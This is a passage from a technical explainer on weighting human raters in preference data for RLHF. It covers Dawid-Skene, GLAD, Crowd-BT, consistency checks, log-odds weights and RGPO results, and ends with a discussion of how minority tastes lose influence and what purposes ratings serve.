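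The raters must also be better than chance on the whole. In the ten comparisons above, accuracies of 0.76, 0.89 and 0.89 fit the votes exactly as well as accuracies of 0.24, 0.11 and 0.11 with every label reversed, so the votes alone cannot show whether the raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. The algorithm reaches the higher accuracies because it starts from the majority's labels, and this result is correct only if the majority is usually right.

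The riskiest assumption is that raters make errors independently, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Raykar and colleagues concede that this isn't true in general. For example, almost all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer, so their labels on such cases are correlated.

Copying does more damage. Suppose three raters copy their answers from one source that is right 60 percent of the time, and two others work independently and are right 80 percent of the time. The copiers always vote together, so they win every majority vote. If their label becomes the consensus, they score 100 percent. An independent rater agrees with the consensus when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The independent raters score only 56 percent although they are more accurate, and the labels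 are right only 60 percent of the time.

The algorithm can't correct this error by itself. Three independent raters who are each right 60 percent of the time would all agree on only 28 percent of comparisons, so under the method's assumptions, three people who never disagree must be close to perfect. The wrong solution fits the votes better than the right one, and more votes from the same five people would only increase the algorithm's confidence in it. A developer who knew about the copying could count the three copiers as one voter. A simple majority of that vote and the two independent ones would be right 83 percent of the time.

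Raters can share the same errors without cheating. Three conscientious raters might check the name of the South African president on the same outdated web page, or ask the same chatbot. A developer can detect such raters with questions whose answers are known. On twenty of these questions, the copiers would average 12 right answers and the independent raters 16, provided the source is no more accurate on the test questions than on the rest. The developer can combine this evidence with raters' agreement by fixing the labels of the known items and letting the algorithm estimate the others. Agreement scores can also encourage raters to guess what their colleagues will say, which peer-prediction payments try to discourage.

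### Difficulty, short records and comparisons

Dawid-Skene assumes a rater has the same error rates on every comparison, so a rater who happens to receive many close calls looks less accurate than one who receives easy comparisons. Huang and colleagues claim that joint estimation protects such raters, but the model has no term for a comparison's difficulty. When trusted raters split evenly on a comparison, the probability of each label is near one half, so everyone who voted gets about half a mark.

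In *Whose Vote Should Count More*, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues developed GLAD, an image-labelling method that adds a term for item difficulty. The probability that rater $j$ labels item $i$ correctly is $\sigma(a_j b_i)$, where $a_j$ is the rater's skill and $b_i$ is larger for easier items. A rater with a skill of 2 is right 98 percent of the time when $b$ is 2 and 62 percent of the time when $b$ is 0.25, so a mistake on a hard item lowers the estimated skill less than a mistake on an easy one. A negative skill means that the rater usually picks the wrong label, and the method then counts each of that rater's votes as a vote for the opposite label.

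Whitehill and colleagues ran a simulation with 50 raters and 1,000 images, half of them hard. All raters labeled the easy images perfectly. On the hard ones, good raters were right 95 percent of the time and bad raters 54 percent. GLAD got 4.5 percent of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4 percent for Dawid-Skene and 11.2 percent for majority voting. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, which is probably a misprint for 1 to 25. Majority voting would almost never fail with 48 good raters out of 50, and its error rate is about what one would expect with two good raters and 48 bad ones. GLAD's advantage would then come from a crowd in which few raters could label the hard images reliably.

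On real data the gain was smaller. Twenty online workers labeled the smiles in 160 photographs as either enjoyment or merely social. GLAD matched the labels of two certified experts on 125 photographs, compared with 115 for majority voting. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, also model how sharply an item separates good raters from bad and how easily a rater can guess it. They argue that the original Dawid-Skene model fails to reproduce the patterns found in real rating data, and that this failure biases the models trained on its labels.

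Short records also lead to extreme estimates. Pullin and colleagues observe that the usual algorithm often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in the 1979 paper. Such estimates are implausible, and nobody can outvote a rater whose estimated accuracy is exactly 1, because that rater's vote multiplies the other label's probability by zero.

Raykar and colleagues prevent this with a prior. For a rater's accuracy on comparisons where A is the better response, their update becomes

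$$e_j(A,A) = \frac{u - 1 + \sum_i g_i(A)\,\mathbf{1}[v_{ij}=A]}{u + w - 2 + \sum_i g_i(A)},$$

where the developer chooses $u$ and $w$. Setting them to 9 and 3 adds eight right answers out of ten imaginary ones, the same adjustment that smooths a score on known-answer questions. The developer can choose more favourable values for a trusted expert. A psychiatrist's licence could count in this way at first, and matter less as the votes accumulated.

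The same paper shows how a rater's accuracy determines the weight of their vote. If a rater has accuracy $a$ on both labels, each vote moves the log-odds of the label by $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which is 2.20 at an accuracy of 0.9, 0.41 at 0.6, and zero at 0.5, where a vote has no influence. One vote from a rater at 0.9 can therefore outweigh five opposing votes from raters at 0.6, but not six.

Raykar and colleagues also train a classifier to predict the label from the item itself while they score the raters. The classifier's prediction replaces the prior odds in the label estimate. This is useful when only one person judges each comparison, since plain Dawid-Skene then has no agreement between raters to measure. But the raters' scores then depend partly on the model being trained, so a mistake it learned from many raters can lower the scores of the few who avoid it.

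Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, brings rater reliability into the Bradley-Terry formula. Each rater has a probability $q$ of following the preference that the formula predicts, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. If $d$ is the reward of A minus the reward of B, then

$$P(\text{rater picks A}) = q\,\sigma(d) + (1-q)\,\sigma(-d).$$

A rater whose $q$ is 0.9 picks A 68 percent of the time when $d$ is 1, and 89 percent of the time when $d$ is 5. However large the difference becomes, the rater still picks the worse response about one time in ten. Under the model with the multiplier $c$, used to select raters, anyone with a positive $c$ almost always picks the better response once the difference is large enough. Crowd-BT therefore suits people who sometimes misread the task or press the wrong button, whereas the multiplier suits people who notice only large differences. Like GLAD, both models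 predict more errors on close comparisons, because the reward difference serves as a measure of how easy the comparison is.

### Comparing raters with themselves

All these methods judge a rater by other people's votes, but a developer can instead check whether a rater's own judgements are stable. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) start from survey research since the 1960s, which has found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. They argue that before combining raters' answers, a developer should check whether they express preferences at all.

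The simplest check is to repeat items, as in the tests for careless work. If a rater judges $n$ items twice, and $v_i$ and $v_i'$ are the two votes on item $i$, the consistency score is the share of votes that stayed the same:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[v_i = v_i'].$$

On a scale from 0 to 100, two ratings count as the same if they differ by no more than a set amount, such as 15 points. The formula also works when the developer rewords an item between the two occasions without changing its meaning, or swaps the positions of the two responses. For related items, the paper proposes correlating the rater's answers to different questions about the same value.

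Each check catches a different kind of inconsistency. A rater who always picks the response on the left scores 100 percent when the layout stays the same and 0 percent when the developer swaps the responses. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest combining the results into one reliability score, using either a weighted average or the lowest result. If a rater scores 0.9 for time, 0.8 for wording and 0.4 for order, the equally weighted average is 0.7 and the lowest is 0.4, so the choice of method can decide whether the rater stays in the pool. Much of the scheme is still a proposal.

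| Proposal | What the developer compares or does | Test in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency over time | The same item on two occasions | 44 conflicting repeats in PRISM |
| Consistency across wordings | Two versions with the same meaning | Three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms, and a survey of 15 people |
| Consistency across orders | The same responses in swapped positions | None |
| Consistency across related items | Different items about the same value | None of the proposed correlation; a different measure in PluriHarms |
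| Combined reliability score | Averages the results or takes the lowest | None |
| Weights in reward-model training | Multiplies each rater's loss by the score | None |

A rater can be consistently wrong and still pass tests of wording and order. Someone who reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant "supportive" can pass them all by consistently judging the wrong quality. Psychiatrist C, who gave nearly every response a 2 for boundaries, would probably have repeated most of those scores, but that wouldn't show whether C had read the scale correctly.

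Inconsistency is ambiguous too, because careful raters waver between nearly equal responses. If a rater would pick A 60 percent of the time, two independent judgements of the same pair will match only 52 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a weak preference can be worth training on. A developer who wants to find careless raters should therefore repeat comparisons in which one response is clearly better, or the score will penalise people for being undecided.

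The paper recommends at least 15 to 20 repeats for each rater, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that raters don't answer from memory. As with twenty known-answer questions, that is enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank the other raters.

### What the tests found

In PRISM, some users scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. One gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points. After reading the content, they classified 25 as answers without any underlying preference, 14 as preferences the rater made up on the spot, four as signs of confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view. They selected only repeats that conflicted, so the 44 cases can't be used to estimate how often raters contradict themselves.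 A score can also depend on which other responses the rater saw at the time.

The paper's broader figures for PRISM are less reliable. Its main table lists 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 20 percent, while an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold lists 24,138 out of 43,933, or 55 percent. The threshold applies only to the prompts, so the responses may differ. Of the 136 pairs, 70 dropped out once the analysis also required identical responses. Raters for a preference dataset are supposed to give different scores to different responses, so the 44 exact repeats are much better evidence of inconsistency than either percentage.

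In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of differently worded prompts that one researcher judged to have the same meaning, 16.7 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One pair asks for help with dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and one rater scored the two versions 100 and 0. But the average score was also 15 points higher for the first version, which mentions ignoring alarms, so raters may have seen a real difference that the researcher didn't. For two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, the averages were the same and only 5 percent of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart.

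To study the effects on combined labels, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure, dividing the variance of a rater's scores for prompts on one theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected if that rater's prompts were grouped at random. Raters with low ratios, whom the paper regards as consistent, gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than raters with high ratios. The paper reports that in simulations with panels of five raters, filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. This procedure splits the raters at the median and so removes half of them, although the discussion describes it as removing only the most inconsistent raters.

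The ratio is not based on repeated questions. A privacy theme can include both mild and serious requests, and a rater who distinguishes carefully between them will have a higher variance than one who reacts only to the word "privacy". A low ratio might therefore reflect a failure to distinguish between requests as much as stable values. The changed verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but the dataset has no correct answers for checking whether the filtered verdicts were better. The paper leaves open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

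Its statistical model also casts doubt on giving each rater a single consistency score. Traits such as age, education and politics barely predicted the ratios. About 51 percent of the remaining variance was associated with the theme of the prompts and only 11 percent with the rater. In these data, a rater's ratio on one theme poorly predicts their ratio on another.

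## Turning scores into weights and training on weighted feedback

If one rater is right 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent, a developer could give the better rater's vote one and a half times the weight of the other's, or five times. For a choice between two responses, probability theory determines the right ratio, provided that the developer knows the raters' accuracies and the raters make errors independently.

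### The best weight for a known accuracy

Suppose rater $j$ picks the better response with probability $p_j$, whichever response that is, and A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. If A is better, each vote for A had probability $p_j$ and each vote for B had probability $1-p_j$. If B is better, the two probabilities change places. Dividing the probability of all the votes in one case by their probability in the other gives the odds that A is better:

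$$\frac{P(A \text{ better} \mid \text{votes})}{P(B \text{ better} \mid \text{votes})} = \prod_{j \text{ chose } A} \frac{p_j}{1-p_j} \prod_{j \text{ chose } B} \frac{1-p_j}{p_j}$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

$$\ln(\text{odds of A}) = \sum_{j \text{ chose } A} w_j - \sum_{j \text{ chose } B} w_j, \qquad w_j = \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

A is more likely to be better when this total is positive. Under these assumptions, no other way of combining the votes makes fewer mistakes on average.

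The method of Raykar and colleagues, described earlier, uses these same weights. A rater with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 and one with an accuracy of 0.6 has 0.41, so one rater at 0.9 outvotes five at 0.6 but not six. An accuracy below 0.5 gives a negative weight, so a vote for A from such a rater counts as evidence for B. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), which combines the answers of language models rather than people, allows negative weights for weak models. If all the weights are positive, weighting can change the label only where raters disagree.

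Weights proportional to accuracy are simpler, but they differ far too little between raters. A rater who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 0.9, so two raters at 0.6 can outvote her with a combined 1.2. In a panel of her and four raters at 0.6, her side wins only if at least two of the others join it, so these weights give exactly the same labels as equal votes. Those labels are right 79 percent of the time. With the log-odds weights, the four together can't outvote her, so the label is always her choice and is right 90 percent of the time.

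This advantage depends on the developer's estimate of her accuracy. The table shows how often the label is right if the developer weights her as 0.9 accurate but her true accuracy is lower.

| Her true accuracy | Weighted as if 0.9 | Equal votes | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90.0% | 78.6% | 90.0% |
| 0.8 | 80.0% | 75.2% | 80.5% |
| 0.7 | 70.0% | 71.7% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 60.0% | 68.3% | 68.3% |

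If her true accuracy is 0.8, her weight should be 1.39, and four opposing raters should outvote her. Overrating her then lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point. If her true accuracy is 0.7, the developer would have done better with equal votes. A record of 18 right answers out of 20 is consistent with both, since its 95 percent interval runs from about 70 to 97 percent. She should outvote two raters at 0.6 if her accuracy is at the lower end of that interval, and eight if it is at the upper end.

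A cap on the weights limits the damage from such errors. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a vote on product labels with capped weights. People who usually agree with the consensus reach the maximum weight, so their votes count equally.

### Effective panel size

Concentrating weight on a few raters also makes the result depend on fewer people. Statisticians measure this with the effective panel size:

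$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

The effective number of raters is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of raters when all weights are equal, and 1 when one rater has all the weight. For one rater with a weight of 2.20 and three others with weights of 0.41, it is $3.41^2/5.32$, or about 2.2. The better rater has 64 percent of the total weight.

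The loss matters when the developer wants to estimate how opinion is divided, for instance to make a soft label. If the population is evenly split, the share estimated from four random people has a standard error of 25 percentage points with equal votes and 34 points with these unequal weights. A pool of 100 raters, ten with an accuracy of 0.9 and the rest with 0.6, has an effective size of about 54.

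When a comparison has a right answer, a small effective size can be worth accepting. Log-odds weights reduce the panel of five to an effective size of 2.7, but they make its labels more accurate than equal votes do. If the developer has misjudged the rater with the most weight, the others can do little to correct her errors.

### Three ways to discount a vote in training

A developer can also train on the individual votes without first settling on a label, and reduce the influence of unreliable raters in the loss. The simplest case is a single vote for A, where $d$ is the reward of A minus the reward of B.

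The simplest method, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes, multiplies the ordinary loss by a number $m$, giving $-m\log\sigma(d)$. Another multiplies $d$ by a rater's number $c$ inside the Bradley-Terry formula, giving $-\log\sigma(cd)$. Papers usually call this number $\beta$, the rater's rationality, but it is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. Crowd-BT assumes that the rater follows the formula's preference with probability $q$, so its loss is $-\log[q\,\sigma(d) + (1-q)\,\sigma(-d)]$.

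The gradient of the loss measures how strongly the vote pulls $d$ upward. For the three methods, the pulls are

$$m\,\sigma(-d), \qquad c\,\sigma(-cd), \qquad \frac{(2q-1)\,\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)}{q\,\sigma(d) + (1-q)\,\sigma(-d)}.$$

The table uses $m = 0.5$, $c = 0.5$ and $q = 0.75$, all of which halve the pull when the rewards are equal.

| One vote for A | Model favours B by 3 | Rewards equal | Model favours A by 3 |
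|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Loss multiplied by 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| $c = 0.5$ inside the formula | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| $q = 0.75$ | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

A multiplier of 0.5 halves a vote's pull at every reward difference. It changes how much a rater counts relative to others, but not what the model would learn from that rater alone. If the rater picks A on 82 percent of similar comparisons, training on those votes stops at a reward difference of 1.5, whatever the multiplier. With $c$ at 0.5, it stops at 3, because under the formula, 82 percent agreement from an imprecise rater implies a larger difference. A vote for A from such a rater therefore still has a pull of 0.09 when the model already favours A by 3.

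The number $c$ is also closely related to the log-odds weight, because the log-odds that a rater picks the better of two responses are $c|d|$ when the responses' rewards differ by $|d|$. A rater with twice another's $c$ therefore deserves twice the weight on any given comparison.

With $q$, a vote that strongly contradicts the reward model has almost no effect, because the formula treats it as a probable mistake. This protects training from careless clicks but also weakens votes that could correct the model's errors.

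*RE-PO* uses a similar idea. Its algorithm estimates the probability $w$ that each recorded label is correct, given the current model and the rater's reliability. It then trains on both possible answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[w\log\sigma(d) + (1-w)\log\sigma(-d)\big]$$

The pull of this loss is $w - \sigma(d)$, so training moves the model's prediction toward $w$. For a rater with $q = 0.75$ whose vote contradicts a reward difference of 3, $w$ is 0.13, and the pull is the same 0.08 as in the table. Each rater's new reliability is the average $w$ of their labels.

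*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* goes further and gives every comparison its own $q$. This creates as many weights as comparisons, so the data can't determine them without further assumptions. The method assumes that most comparisons are reliable and uses a penalty to concentrate the discounts on the minority that fit badly, which can include correct but unusual preferences.

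To allow for differences between subjects, some methods that Liu and colleagues review let $c$ vary with the type of prompt, and others let it depend on information about the rater. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) had already defined $c$ as a function of both the rater and the pair being compared. More detailed versions need more votes from each rater. To handle raters with few votes, *PEBS* (2026) uses shrinkage, which pulls each rater's estimate toward the pool's, much as adding imaginary answers smooths a score on known-answer questions.

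### Learning the weights along with the rewards

A developer who doesn't know the raters' $c$ values can estimate them during training. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do this for simulated robots, using comparisons between pairs of movements. If $y$ is 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B, the gradient of the loss with respect to $c$ is

$$\big[\sigma(cd) - y\big]\,d.$$

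Training moves $c$ in the opposite direction. On average, $c$ rises for a rater who agrees with the current rewards, moves toward zero for one who votes at random, and falls below zero for one who consistently disagrees. A negative $c$ reverses the rater's votes, as a negative skill does in GLAD.

However, the votes don't determine the scale or sign of the $c$ values and rewards. Doubling every $c$ and halving every reward gives the same predictions, so Hosseini and colleagues fix the scale by dividing by the largest value. Reversing the sign of every $c$ and every reward also gives the same predictions, but the robot would then learn the opposite of what the raters wanted. The researchers start with all rewards at zero and all raters equally trusted, which lets the majority determine the sign.

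In simulations with three reliable raters and one reversed rater, who tended to choose the worse movement, the method worked in all 200 runs when the rewards started at zero, but in only 36 percent when they started at large random values. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, the method starting from zero learned the wrong direction every time. In pools of ten raters, it succeeded in about 99 percent of runs whenever reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones.

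Hosseini and colleagues also tested the method on four simulated control tasks, where it learned good behaviour in cases where equal weighting failed. All the raters were programs whose type was known. Among human raters, a minority who consistently wanted something different would look just like the reversed raters, and the method would train against their preferences.

Learned reliabilities can also be wrong when most raters are good. *REALM* (2026) describes how to learn one expertise value per rater while training a language model on noisy labels. In tests with known expertise, the learned values ranked the raters correctly. On four datasets with more than two possible answers, raters with a true value of 0.9 received values between 0.81 and 0.99. But on PIQA, which has only two, even the reliable rater received 0.28. Preference training may have the same problem, because a choice between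 two chatbot responses also has only two answers unless raters can declare a tie.

### RGPO, from votes to a weighted loss

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which Huang and colleagues published in July 2026, combines several of these steps. It starts with the Dawid-Skene estimates, in which the label can be A, B or a tie. It excludes comparisons from training if their most probable label is a tie.

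Each rater's reliability $q_j$ is the average of their accuracies on the three labels. It differs from the $q$ in Crowd-BT and from the share of votes that are correct. A rater who always identifies the better response but never declares a tie scores 1, 1 and 0 on the three labels, for an average of 0.67. The mean score on MultiPref was 0.646. Some raters scored below 0.4, but the paper attributes most of these low scores to short records, so they are weak evidence of the raters' ability.

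RGPO then measures how far reliable raters agree on each comparison. Leaving out votes for a tie, it gives each remaining rater a share of the weight in proportion to $q_j$. If $P$ is the total share for A, the entropy is

$$H = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P).$$

Entropy is 1 when the weighted vote is evenly split and 0 when it is unanimous. The consistency is $s = 1 - H$, and the multiplier for the comparison's DPO loss is

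$$\tilde s = \tfrac12\big(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 by default. Since $s$ is never negative, the multiplier is never below one half. If five raters are equally reliable, the multipliers are as follows:

| Vote | Consistency $s$ | Multiplier $\tilde s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 5 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

A unanimous comparison thus counts 1.7 times as much as a 3-to-2 one, compared with 34 times without the tanh step. Differences in rater reliability matter even less. If the dissenter in the 4-to-1 vote has a reliability of 0.8 and the others have 0.6, the multiplier falls only from 0.64 to 0.59. This step weights votes in proportion to the reliability scores, which gives much flatter weights than log-odds would.

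In the paper's example, two raters preferred A and two preferred B on a question about ways to keep food warm, and RGPO made A the winner. Huang and colleagues describe the weight of evenly split comparisons as minimal, but the formula gives them a weight of about half. An appendix mentions normalising the weights to the range from 0 to 1, but the formula already keeps them in that range. If the code also rescaled the weights so that the lowest became 0, evenly split comparisons would have no effect.

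### Results with RGPO

Huang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on helpfulness judgements from two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons with four votes each, and the other dataset, from HelpSteer2, has 11,824 comparisons.

They added RGPO to DPO and to two related training methods, SimPO and IPO. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) and doesn't need the frozen copy of the model. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the winning and losing responses instead of an ever larger one. The baselines gave all votes equal weight and also left out tied comparisons.

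The tests were AlpacaEval 2, with 805 prompts, and Arena-Hard, with 500 harder ones. In both, a language model compares each response with one from an older version of GPT-4 and picks a winner. The table gives the win rates without and with RGPO. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for the judge's bias toward long responses, and a dagger marks gains that the paper reports as statistically significant.

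| Data | Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Llama | DPO | 35.6 → 38.3† | 43.7 → 46.6† |
| MultiPref | Llama | SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3† | 36.1 → 37.6 |
| MultiPref | Llama | IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 |
| MultiPref | Qwen | DPO | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref | Qwen | SimPO | 73.1 → 80.1† | 82.8 → 85.2† |
| MultiPref | Qwen | IPO | 54.6 → 55.8† | 81.3 → 80.9 |
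| HelpSteer2 | Llama | DPO | 28.8 → 31.8† | 35.0 → 36.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3† | 6.1 → 26.1† |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen | DPO | 44.3 → 46.4† | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen | SimPO | 31.0 → 38.5† | 56.7 → 64.9† |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen | IPO | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

All twelve AlpacaEval results and ten of the twelve Arena-Hard results improved. Most of the gains outside SimPO are small. The settings list a single random seed, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs.

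RGPO's largest gain, 20 points on Arena-Hard, came when Llama was trained with SimPO, which had done badly without it. Llama scored 36.9 before any preference training and 26.1 with RGPO, so training on these comparisons still made it worse. Qwen started at 49.1 on AlpacaEval, and training on HelpSteer2 with any of the three methods lowered its score, with or without RGPO.

The HelpSteer2 results also provide little evidence about weighting people, because the dataset doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues used a rating's position in the list as a substitute for the rater's identity, treating all the ratings listed third, for example, as one person's. They found different scoring patterns at different positions and took this as evidence that the positions carry useful information. But one comparison printed in the paper has six ratings and another has five, so the positions don't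 all cover the same comparisons. Some of the differences may come from the comparisons rather than the raters.

MultiPref does identify its raters, and the paper reports further tests with Llama and DPO on that dataset:

| Training on MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with equal votes | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| DPO after removing unsure votes | 38.7 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
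| RGPO's loss multiplier without its label estimation | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| RGPO's label estimation without its loss multiplier | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |
| Full RGPO with $\lambda = 3$ | 41.9 | 39.1 | 45.2 |
| Full RGPO with $s$ itself as the multiplier | 39.1 | 35.5 | not given |

Most of the improvement came from changing the labels and discarding more comparisons. The loss multiplier alone did about as well as ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval and slightly worse on Arena-Hard. Raising $\lambda$ to 3 narrowed the multipliers to between 0.50 and 0.66 but gave the best AlpacaEval scores. Using $s$ itself as the multiplier, which makes the weights most unequal, removed the gain. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the unscaled weights being small overall, but these results give little reason to think that strong weighting in the loss helps.

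The label estimation also produces many more ties. On MultiPref, their share rose from 12 to 29 percent, which left 7,424 comparisons for training instead of 9,177. On HelpSteer2, it rose from 12 to 32 percent. The smaller dataset explains the shorter training time that the paper presents as a benefit of RGPO, since DPO training with Llama became 19 percent faster on 19 percent fewer comparisons.

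Removing doubtful comparisons might therefore explain much of the gain, even without scores for raters. The paper tested one simple filter, which removed the 4 percent of votes that raters had marked as unsure or random guesses, much less than RGPO discarded. This produced about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard but lowered the uncorrected AlpacaEval score. A closer test would drop the 3,037 comparisons whose votes were most evenly divided when all raters counted equally, then train with ordinary DPO on the rest. If that matched RGPO, the reliability scores would have added nothing.

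### Other comparisons with equal votes

*Trustworthy Active Learning through Reputation and Weighted Voting Mechanisms*, a 2025 workshop paper, tests reputation more directly, but on images and with simulated raters. It uses active learning, in which the model being trained picks which items people label next. In each of 250 rounds, an image classifier selected the 16 images with the most uncertain predictions, and panels of 5, 15 or 30 simulated raters voted on each label.

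Each rater was an expert on one of ten image classes, with an average accuracy of 40, 70 or 98 percent on that class. The settings imply an average of about 22 percent on the other classes. Raters had a separate reputation for each class, based on agreement with other raters, past accuracy, or both in equal parts. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits when raters averaged 98 percent on the class they were expert in.

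| Source of reputation | 5 raters | 15 raters | 30 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other raters | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| Agreement and past accuracy | 69% | 85% | 96% |
| Past accuracy | 69% | 83% | 95% |
| Baseline | 57% | 57% | 57% |

According to the paper's text, agreement alone gave the lowest results on the digits, but the table shows that it gave the highest at this level of expertise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, scores that included past accuracy did up to 3 points better. The number of raters affected the results far more than the kind of reputation.

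An equal vote by the same raters would improve as the panel grew, so the baseline, which is the same for every panel size, can't be such a vote. With 30 expert raters, the right label would receive about nine votes on average, and each wrong label between two and three. A simple count would usually find the right answer, so the gain from 57 to 98 percent can't be credited to reputation.

Measured effects on preference models are scarce. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match their real preferences. In a setting where raters were likely to make mistakes, the adjusted preference models valued factual accuracy more than models trained with existing methods. This is useful for comparisons like the one about the South African president, but the paper's abstract doesn't give the size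 of the effect.

Equal votes are hard to improve on when a panel is large and its members are accurate. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites three earlier studies as evidence that, with 10 to 20 fairly accurate raters, a simple majority does better than Dawid-Skene or GLAD. Fifteen independent raters who are each right 80 percent of the time produce a correct majority in 99.6 percent of comparisons, so weighting can add almost nothing. Four such raters, the number in MultiPref, are right about 90 percent of the time if a coin flip settles ties. Weighting could help more with a panel that small, but only if the raters differ in accuracy and the developer can measure the difference.

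## When raters differ in taste rather than accuracy

Methods that score raters by their agreement with other raters, such as Dawid-Skene, count a minority's taste as error. How much influence the minority loses depends on how often tastes differ and how the developer turns scores into weights.

### Three raters against two

Suppose five raters judge the same large set of comparisons. On 70 percent of them, all five choose the same response. On the other 30 percent, the responses differ mainly in length, and three raters always choose the shorter response while two always choose the longer one. If the developer scores each rater against the majority, the three who prefer shorter responses are 100 percent accurate and the other two are 70 percent accurate.

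An accuracy of exactly 1 would mean an infinite log-odds weight, so the developer caps accuracies at 0.99. Each of the three then has a weight of ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.60, and each of the two has ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. In a soft label for a contested comparison, the full answer's share falls from 40 percent to

$$\frac{2 \times 0.85}{2 \times 0.85 + 3 \times 4.60} \approx 11\%.$$

With equal votes, training on such a comparison would stop when the brief answer's reward is 0.41 higher. With the weighted label, the gap grows to about 2.1, so the reward model learns a strong preference that the group doesn't have. If the developer instead calculates the probability that the brief answer is better, as the Dawid-Skene method does, the result is above 99.999 percent. Weights proportional to accuracy distort the result less, giving the full answer 32 percent of the weighted vote.

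The loss depends on how often length happens to matter in the set:

| Contested comparisons | Accuracy of the two | Weight of each | Full answer's share of the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 2.20 | 24% |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.85 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.4 | −0.41 | Votes for it count against it |

The two raters' taste is the same in every row. Once more than half the comparisons are contested, their weights turn negative, and each vote for a full answer counts as evidence for the brief one. Their low weight also applies to other questions. With 30 percent of comparisons contested, one member of the majority would outvote both of them in a dispute about a fact.

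### What a rating is for

Whether the two raters have a complaint depends on why the developer asked them. Coyne distinguishes three purposes, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. OpenAI's researchers described their work on InstructGPT this way, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Raters should therefore get more weight the more closely they match the designers' choices, and the designers may overrule them at will. If the designers like full answers, the three raters in the majority are the unreliable ones.

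When ratings are used as evidence, they help to establish a fact. If that fact does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as the correct dose of a medicine, people who know the subject should count for more. Reliability weights suit this purpose because designers have more reason to believe the next answer from someone who has usually been right.

The fact being rated may also be a community's opinion, such as whether most people find an expression offensive. A rater who judges public opinion well could then deserve extra weight, but the usual method is to sample the community and count everyone equally. Coyne advises against judging these raters by their agreement with one another, and recommends a soft label. If the five raters are a fair sample of users, 40 percent is the right estimate, and weighting the raters replaced it with a wrong one.

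When raters act as an authority, they settle a question on behalf of the public, rather like a small legislature. The designers must follow their votes because the raters represent the public, whether or not the raters know more than the designers do. A lone rater has no such authority, but Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers consent.

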